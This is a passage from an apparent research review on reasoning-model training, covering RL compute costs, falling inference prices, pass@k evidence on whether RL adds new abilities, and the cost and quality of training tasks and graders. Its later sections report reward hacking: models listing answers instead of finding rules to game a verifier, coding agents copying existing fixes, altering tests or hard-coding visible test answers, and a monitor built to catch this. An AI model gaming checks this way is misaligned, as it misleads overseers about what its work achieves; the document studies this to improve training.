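The calculation needs several assumptions beyond the slopes. Jones studied programs that play board games, and both estimates predate reasoning models, so the exchange rate between training and inference may be different now. Ord also takes a ratio from one mathematics contest, where the RL curve covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and applies it to a million-fold increase. He uses that ratio for broad improvements like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which a contest score may not measure well. Finally,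 he assumes that training methods stay the same throughout the increase, though they will probably change.

The million-fold figure has little value as a forecast, because modest errors in the two links multiply. Suppose 100 times the training compute were worth about 316 times the inference compute, which is 2.5 tenfold increases instead of 3. Suppose also that RL needed 1.75 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of 2. The total would then be 2.5 × 1.75 ≈ 4.4 tenfold increases, or about 24,000 times the RL compute. That is still very expensive, but it's about a fortieth of the million-fold figure.

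Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his own estimate of how RL compute converts into capability, that growth had delivered something like the full gain from one GPT generation to the next. Repeating that gain through compute alone would multiply the total cost by about a million.

Even with these numbers, developers should keep spending on RL. If a GPT-sized step takes two tenfold increases in pretraining, three in inference or six in RL, then one tenfold increase brings a half, a third or a sixth of a step. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord suggested dividing compute in proportion to these returns, with perhaps three parts for pretraining, two for inference and one for RL. He expected pretraining's share to shrink as good text ran out.

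### The falling price of a given capability

Epoch AI argued that the extra cost of longer answers is temporary, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Companies distil large models into smaller ones, write more efficient software for running them, and buy chips that do more computing per dollar. They also train models to reach the same answers with fewer tokens.

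Its example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well on low effort with about 5 million. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. Over a full year, that rate would be a fall of about fivefold, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

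A later paper, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), estimates a faster fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. By his comparison, the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so quickly.

Benchmark prices may overstate what users gain. Epoch AI warned that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also expected that models below some size can't be strong general agents, no matter how well developers train them, which would eventually slow the trend. Roodman's five benchmarks leave out the long, messy office tasks where such weaknesses would matter most.

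Still, at these rates, much of Ord's cost barrier is temporary. Suppose a new model can do a valuable task but costs 100 times what anyone will pay. If the price falls fivefold a year, the task becomes affordable in just under three years. At tenfold it takes two years, and at Roodman's rate about 22 months. The newest capabilities can remain very expensive, because by the time one becomes cheap, developers will have introduced others that use even more tokens.

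Total bills can also rise while prices fall. Semafor's *AI tokens may be starting to rival labor costs* (2026) reports that Charles Phillips, co-founder of the private equity firm Recognize, told a conference in April 2026 that companies were paying less per unit but more in total. This is weak support for Ord, since a company's bill also grows when its staff use AI for more things.

### Longer thinking or longer tasks

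Some of the growth in tokens comes from models doing bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a model doing a day's work will write more than one doing an hour's work. Suppose an hour of a programmer's work costs $120 and a model can do it for $12. If the model can do an eight-hour job for $96, it has used eight times as much compute, but it still costs a tenth of the programmer's $960. By this argument, developers are buying progress with inference compute only when the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

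Ord had used nearly the same measure in December 2025. He took a METR chart showing how long a task each model could complete at each level of spending, and divided the spending by the time a person would need for the task. At the task length where each model was cheapest by this measure, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per hour of human work and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

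The models became far more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

Models on the chart with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that pattern continues, part of METR's trend comes from spending that few customers would match. Ord calls the evidence moderate. He acknowledges that the chart covered a small selection of models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1. He suspects those estimates were several times too high.

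The Alignment Forum post takes the opposite view of 2025, suggesting that most of the year's progress was in completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with some exceptions, such as the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post frames the question better than Ord's token counts do, but it has no measurements to answer it, because its graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord's measurements are uncertain. METR could resolve much of this by publishing comparable cost figures for each model's results.

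### Shorter reasoning and Ord's later forecasts

Developers can make models more concise. Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. Meta's penalty on long reasoning also shortened Muse Spark's answers on some tests, at least for a while. So the 30-fold increase that Ord found in Sonnet 3.7 may have included a good deal of padding that later models can avoid.

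There is probably a limit to how far RL can compress reasoning. A language model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and it sees little sign that RL fits more reasoning steps into each pass. Models are rapidly getting better at reasoning within a single pass, but Epoch AI doesn't attribute this to RL, and further improvement may require larger models that cost more per token. This supports Ord's main argument that RL mostly teaches a model to use its tokens well, and that difficult work still takes many tokens.

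Longer answers could also bring smaller gains. A model can attend to only so much text at once, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Past that point, it has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. Ord, who expected longer reasoning to take over from RL, guessed in a comment on his later work that its gains would become somewhat weaker there. The usual curves stop before reaching that point.

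Ord's forecast for the whole field is milder than the million-fold figure might suggest. In February 2026, he said that the contribution of growing compute to AI progress might roughly halve, and that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" with only a little in 2026. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before matching pretraining and about tenfold again after that. By his rule, that roughly hundredfold increase would let a model match its predecessor with a tenth of the tokens, or be considerably more capable with the same number.

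He also said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, partly because developers were spending more on inference. METR reports the best result a model can achieve more or less regardless of cost, so a rising trend wouldn't refute his concern about costs.

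## Does reasoning training add abilities the base model lacked?

Reasoning training can give a model abilities that it effectively lacked before, mostly by teaching it to combine skills it already had. In mathematics, which researchers have studied most, the training mainly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. Sometimes the trained model also can no longer find solutions that it could find before.

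The answer affects how long the gains can last. If training only makes the model produce existing solutions more often, it can at best raise pass@1 to the base model's pass@k at large k. Further progress then requires a better base model. If training can build abilities that the base model lacked, each round gives the next one more abilities to build on, which raises the limit.

### The evidence for a limit

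*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for a fixed limit. It compares models before and after reasoning training, with the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem for both. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other tests covered programming and questions about images.

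With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

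Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 15.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

A base model given hundreds of attempts could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME. The AIME result is reassuring, but the sample is tiny. They also saw the same pattern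 in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

They also tracked one model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues interpret the decline in the last column as the model's abilities shrinking, but some of it may come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems. Most of the decline came after step 150, when pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the test problems, which looks like overfitting. By step 450 the model had seen each training problem about 29 times. At step 150, pass@256 on the test problems was at or slightly above the base model's level for three of the other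 five RL algorithms they tried.

Even if the base model sets the limit, the trained models were still far below it. The best algorithm reached a pass@1 of 28% on the test problems at step 150, while the base model's pass@256 was 69%. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model past its base.

### Longer training on less familiar tasks

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, claimed the opposite, that RL does expand what a model can solve if it runs for long enough, especially outside the subjects where the base model is already strong. According to *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and used GRPO, with several changes to keep the model trying varied answers. For example, training penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and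 ProRL periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

With a penalty of λ = 0.2, training can raise a 0.1% chance of a correct answer to at most 13%. Replacing the reference copy and continuing to train could then raise it to 96%. In theory, then, the penalty limits only how far the model moves between replacements.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested the resulting models question by question, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Two equally capable models would have shown roughly equal gains and losses by chance, so this is a real net loss at those budgets. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, where ProRL had predicted they would be concentrated.

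Results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained one 30%. On three other tasks, including a planning puzzle named BoxNet, the first version of ProRL's model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

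The comparison probably understates what RL can add. Wu and colleagues used a baseline model that had learned from text written by R1, which had been through large-scale RL, so the baseline already had some of what RL had taught R1.

### Combining known skills

Mathematics problems are poor tests of whether an ability is new because nobody knows everything a model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that transform a string of letters. A model first learns what each function does, then has to predict the result of applying one to the output of another, as in f(g(x)).

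Yuan and colleagues concluded that RL teaches models new skills by composing old ones. They dispute that a narrowing pass@k gap at large k always means the model learned nothing new. Their task has 24 basic functions, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reused them. The published datasets include 500,000 RL problems with single functions, 500,000 with pairs, and a test set for chains of up to eight.

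Other experiments suggest that this happens under some conditions and fails under others. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, trained models on the pairs, and tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after RL on single problems | Accuracy after RL that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
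| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains reflect better combining more than a new ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a starker result for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of features it had never trained on, such as a rotating box that also moves. But it stayed near zero on different kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

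Results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL often scored above 69% on separate skills, but they usually failed problems that required two of those skills together and almost never found a new kind of strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that programming differs because a programmer can often join two working modules, while combining two mathematical ideas may require another idea.

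Prior exposure to combinations matters too. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned a model on algebra problems and then applied RL to chains of three to five problems. When the fine-tuning data included chains of two, RL extended the skill to longer chains. Without them, RL did not help, even though the model could do every individual step. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Yuan and colleagues' result. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. In its experiments, RL helped only when the starting model already produced a complete solution some of the time. That fits GRPO, in which a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal.

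That condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because long solutions consist of short ones. Take a made-up task in which the model must get every step right:

| Chance of getting each step right | 4-step task | 10-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |

A model in the top row would solve the 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so RL on that task alone would fail. But the model could learn from the 4-step task. If that raised its reliability to 80%, it could move on to 10 steps, and then to 20. Training would only make good steps more frequent at each stage, but the model would end up able to do something it practically never did before. This requires tasks of graded difficulty, and what the model learns on short tasks must carry over to long ones.

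The order of training may matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combining them.

### The same training can widen and narrow a model's range

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for both effects in the same models. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B, using 48,000 mathematics problems. The Gemma model had already been through instruction tuning, so only the Qwen model was a true base model. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers to each of 512 questions per step. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. The Qwen results were:

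| Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

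Pass@1024 fell on two of the three mathematics tests for Qwen and on all three for Gemma. The AIME changes are very weak evidence, however. Qwen's fall on the 2024 exam came from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its rise on the 2025 exam also came from two problems. The GPQA figure is also odd, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model that varies its answers will eventually get each one right. The trained model's lower score means that it kept giving the same wrong answers to a few questions.

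BoxNet, a set of puzzles in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives the best evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve. With 1,024 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the base model solved only 34. It solved 51 after training on mathematics and 67 after training on a mixture of mathematics and programming. Gemma went from 16 to 30, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one puzzle, Gemma succeeded in none of its 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. Its true success rate before training could still have been up to about 0.29% (the usual 95% bound), so training raised the rate on this puzzle at least 250-fold.

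Some losses were just as clear. After the mixed training, Qwen never solved a programming problem that it had previously solved in 375 of 1,024 attempts. All its new programs were too slow, whereas one of its correct earlier programs had used an efficient sorting method.

Cheng and colleagues had another AI model classify the strategies in 16 answers per question from each of the base and trained Qwen models. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

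That doesn't prove that the strategies were new. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a set of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. At 1%, the set will miss it 85% of the time, and even at 17%, about 5% of the time. A second batch of answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the trained model's answers would suggest novelty only if they contained such strategies at a higher rate. In one example, 11 of 16 trained answers used binary search, a textbook method for finding an item in a sorted list, where the base model had compared every pair. The base model could already use binary search, since it did so on another question.

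Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a mathematical model in which RL shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. In this model, pass@k is most sensitive to problems with success rates near 1/k. Raising a success rate from 0.05% to 0.5% hardly affects pass@1, but it increases the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts from 40% to 99%. The explanation is plausible and covers both gains and losses. But the model can't be used to test whether RL ever creates a strategy, because it assumes that the set never grows.

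Mathematics RL also affected performance in other subjects. Qwen improved from 54% to 66% on a planning test and from 29% to 35% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but fell from 31% to 23% at using tools and from 66% to 60% at following instructions. In one tool-use case, the trained model made the right call but then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. Gemma instead improved at tool use and got worse at planning.

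Forgetting can make later training harder. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), every sampled attempt failed on 20.3% of mathematics questions before RL. RL on mathematics cut that share to 11.7%, while RL on following instructions instead raised it to 64.1%. If a developer then switched to mathematics, the model would initially learn nothing from almost two-thirds of the questions, so the order and mixture of tasks affect how far RL can go.

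### Pretraining and RL in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining and RL interact. They used chess because they could control everything the models saw and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. They then used RL to train models with 20 million to 680 million parameters on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it played the whole solution correctly. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

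The results fitted this formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is pass@1 after RL, C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games. The function f gives the expected score at C_ref, and g gives the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute. The value of g depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T.

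Pretraining therefore helped in two ways. A lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude, and more pretraining tokens made scores rise faster with RL compute. Suppose one model scores 30% at the reference point and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, while a longer-pretrained one scores 40% and gains 8. After a hundredfold increase, they would score 40% and 56%, widening the gap from 10 points to 16.

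Shen and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share that should go to RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the pretrained model was too weak for RL to work well. At larger ones, additional pretraining helped less, and RL became the better use of the extra compute. These are shares of FLOP, and RL's share of chip time would be higher.

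On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues describe such moves as nearly absent, but that is too strong, because a move with a 4% chance would turn up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. The comparison is also with the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show what RL added to the pretrained one.

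RL also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose in the larger models. Meta, by contrast, reported that pass@16 rose steadily on Muse Spark's training problems. The chess models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

A smaller experiment suggests that the link between pretraining and RL also holds outside chess. Shen and colleagues applied RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model that had been pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and steeper gains.

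### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new". A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in the strictest sense a base model can already write any solution, and training can't add one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find a correct solution given enough attempts, and they chose limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic. By that standard, the BoxNet puzzle that went from 0 to 749 successes in 1,024 attempts became solvable. Someone who reserves "new" for strategies the base model could not have assembled from familiar parts would still say RL taught the model nothing new, and *OMEGA*'s near-zero results on such strategies would support them.

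The two sides agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. RL reliably raises pass@1 on the tasks used in training. Pass@k at large k usually stays flat or falls on mathematics that the starting model already handles well. The range of problems a model can solve grows mostly where it rarely succeeded at first. The two sides still disagree about whether longer training on more varied tasks would turn the net losses into net gains, and about how much help a model needs before it can start combining its skills.

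These experiments can't show whether reasoning training adds new abilities to the leading companies' models. None used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the chess models were far smaller. Cheng and colleagues' runs each covered one or two subjects and produced about 1.6 million answers, compared with 5.3 million for the much larger R1-Zero. Larger models have more skills to combine, which favours the optimists' view. But longer training on a narrow set of tasks could narrow a model's abilities further.

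The chess results suggest that a developer with a growing budget should spend a larger share on RL but keep improving the base model, because a better base model starts at a higher level and gains more from additional RL. The evidence for a lasting stall in pretraining is weak, so developers probably don't have to choose between the two yet. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend building basic skills into the base model first, then using RL to teach it to combine them.

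Supervised fine-tuning can restore some of the range that RL loses. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. When Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same dataset with each method, fine-tuning kept or widened its range on all six mathematics tests, while RL narrowed it on four. But fine-tuning can also make a model worse outside mathematics. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a larger model's solutions, it scored 63% on the 2024 AIME, against 33% after RL. On 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen got worse on ten and Gemma got worse on all 14.

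## Will there be enough tasks and reliable graders to train on?

For programming, mathematics and routine office work, developers can probably buy or generate enough tasks, because tasks cost little compared with the computing used to train on them. Reliable graders are harder to get. Even software tests that experts have reviewed often reject correct work or accept wrong work, and stronger models find more of these flaws. Writing, management and research judgement have no simple check, so developers have to train against another model's scores, which brings back many of the problems of RLHF.

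### What makes a task useful

For an analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments. One example they give of an environment is a copy of Airbnb's website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

A task's result has to be checkable. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate software, requires at minimum that the grader fail the task's starting state and pass a finished state that the task's author can reach. This rules out graders that reward doing nothing and graders that no answer can satisfy. A grader can meet this requirement and still accept a wrong result, so *UI-Mate* adds a second stage that stress-tests the graders and repairs them.

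Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success to learn from, compared with 28% of groups of 16. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds around 70% of the time. Nearly every group still contains failures at that point, so the model can still learn from the task, but it would probably learn more from a harder one for the same compute.

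Finally, the tasks have to vary in difficulty as well as subject. Developers can generate endless school arithmetic problems, but a model that has mastered them gains nothing from more. Interviewees wanted a smooth range of difficulty, so that mastering easier tasks helps the model start to solve harder ones that use related skills and that it never solved before.

A fixed set of tasks therefore wears out. Suppose that training multiplies the model's odds of success on every solvable task by 10, then by 10 again, and so on:

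| Task | Success rate at the start | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 | Odds × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of tasks between 2% and 70% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, rewards based only on the final outcome reached their maximum within a few training steps, which left the model almost nothing to learn from.

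Impossible tasks are a practical problem too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, examined programming tasks from real software projects. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. Some had instructions only a few words long, and others had instructions that relied on private Slack discussions. A developer who saves the unsolved tasks for a stronger model may therefore be saving mostly faulty ones.

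### What tasks cost

SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. It puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and says OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies for its ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, though one copy can serve hundreds of tasks. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

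R1-Zero was trained on about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. If a developer could use each task 25 times, as Tan and colleagues did without noticeable harm, a run of that size would need about 13,300 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2.7 million and $27 million. A run with a hundred times as many questions would need 1.3 million tasks, costing between $270 million and $2.7 billion. These figures are rough because Tan and colleagues tested reuse only on mathematics problems, which are much cheaper to write than the tasks priced here.

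The largest AI companies can afford such sums. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Even $2.7 billion would be about 7% of that. The number of tasks needed should also grow more slowly than compute, because each attempt is getting longer.

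In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that developers should pay more per task. They assumed that a training run would make 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt, which would cost $480 at Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400, so they thought it made little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100. They expected developers to spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year and to move away from automatically generated tasks, which they considered less varied and less informative.

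Their company, Mechanize, builds environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The figure of 64 attempts, which they took from DeepSeek's R1, is also doubtful, because R1-Zero made only 16 attempts per question. With 16, the compute would cost $600 instead of $2,400. The principle is still sound, since a bad task wastes the compute a developer spends on it. But the prices Barber and Denain later heard were mostly below the forecast.

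Their interviewees thought money was less of a constraint than quality control. Companies can find experts to write tasks, but struggle to manage them and to make sure the experts aren't just handing the work to a language model. One researcher complained of "a large amount of useless bad environments", meaning carelessly built copies of websites. Many interviewees sell environments and benefit from the belief that good ones are scarce, but the developers who buy them said much the same.

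### Tasks written by models

Generating tasks automatically would remove much of the cost. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a system that writes command-line tasks for models, including the starting files and tests, without human annotation. Existing collections had hundreds at most. Training on the generated tasks improved results on human-curated benchmarks, which is some evidence against Erdil and colleagues' worry about variety.

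Quality is a bigger problem. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments could be carried out. A model training in these environments often failed because of the environment rather than its own mistakes. Verifying the environments improved learning, and combining verification with partial credit for progress worked best.

A model that writes a task in one go may produce one that has no solution, or one whose solution it can't recognise. *AutoGym* (2026) avoids this by establishing a valid solution before generating the task. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs each task with a program that carries out the task to confirm that it is possible, then uses the result to grade the model. These methods suit tasks with a definite end state but offer no obvious way to grade an essay.

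### How models exploit weak graders

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) describes a simple case of reward hacking. A model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and others west, and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The grader applies the model's rule to the same trains and checks the directions, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") without finding a rule.

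To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and applied the model's answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had reasoning training, sometimes used the shortcut, while the models without such training never did. Longer thinking made the shortcut more common: GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

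Those models differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different graders. The copy with the weak grader increasingly relied on the shortcut, while the copy with the renaming check did not. This is good evidence that the grader caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

In programming, the shortcuts include looking up the original fix online and altering the tests. The Qwen team reviewed one model's training attempts and found that those that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training would tend to reinforce this shortcut. The team added a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor that watched for cheating during each attempt. Across three versions of the SWE-bench software test, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly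 rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares make up the total, the overall pass rate fell from 69% to 61% even though the model's real performance improved by half.

Larger projects offer more room for such failures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building programs that ranged from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, which they nearly always passed, but not the tests that combined those features. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates was at least 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in the program's size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

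Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad, because an honest programmer can also write parts that work separately but fail when combined. Either way, a developer who trained on the visible tests would reward broken programs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which is encouraging.

Imperfect tests don't always do much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on the same programming problems with either about 3 or about 105 tests per problem. After 400 steps, the models trained with more tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. In the main experiment, about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, but the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and training didn't make them more common.

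Perhaps the train puzzles turned out differently because listing the trains works on every puzzle, while each of Zhang's weak tests let through particular mistakes that didn't help on other problems. Zhang's models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, may also have been unable to find a general trick. The kind of grading error also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with errors that made the grader too generous as with errors that made it too strict.

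### How hard it is to get tests right

SWE-bench Verified shows that careful checking can miss many faults. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports, and the tests come from the programmers who fixed the bugs. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three experts reviewed every problem.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of those problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the problem description, so any correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

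The 138 problems were ones that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than the rest to be faulty, and the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the problems, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests and copying can each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

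These are benchmarks, but developers also build training tasks from old bug fixes and the tests that came with them. They usually need far more tasks than a benchmark contains and can't have six engineers review each one.

### Work with no simple check

A *rubric* breaks a judgement of quality into separate criteria. For a medical question, it might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for warning about a side effect. Another model checks the answer against each criterion. An answer that meets the first and third would earn 7 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.7, and training then proceeds as usual.

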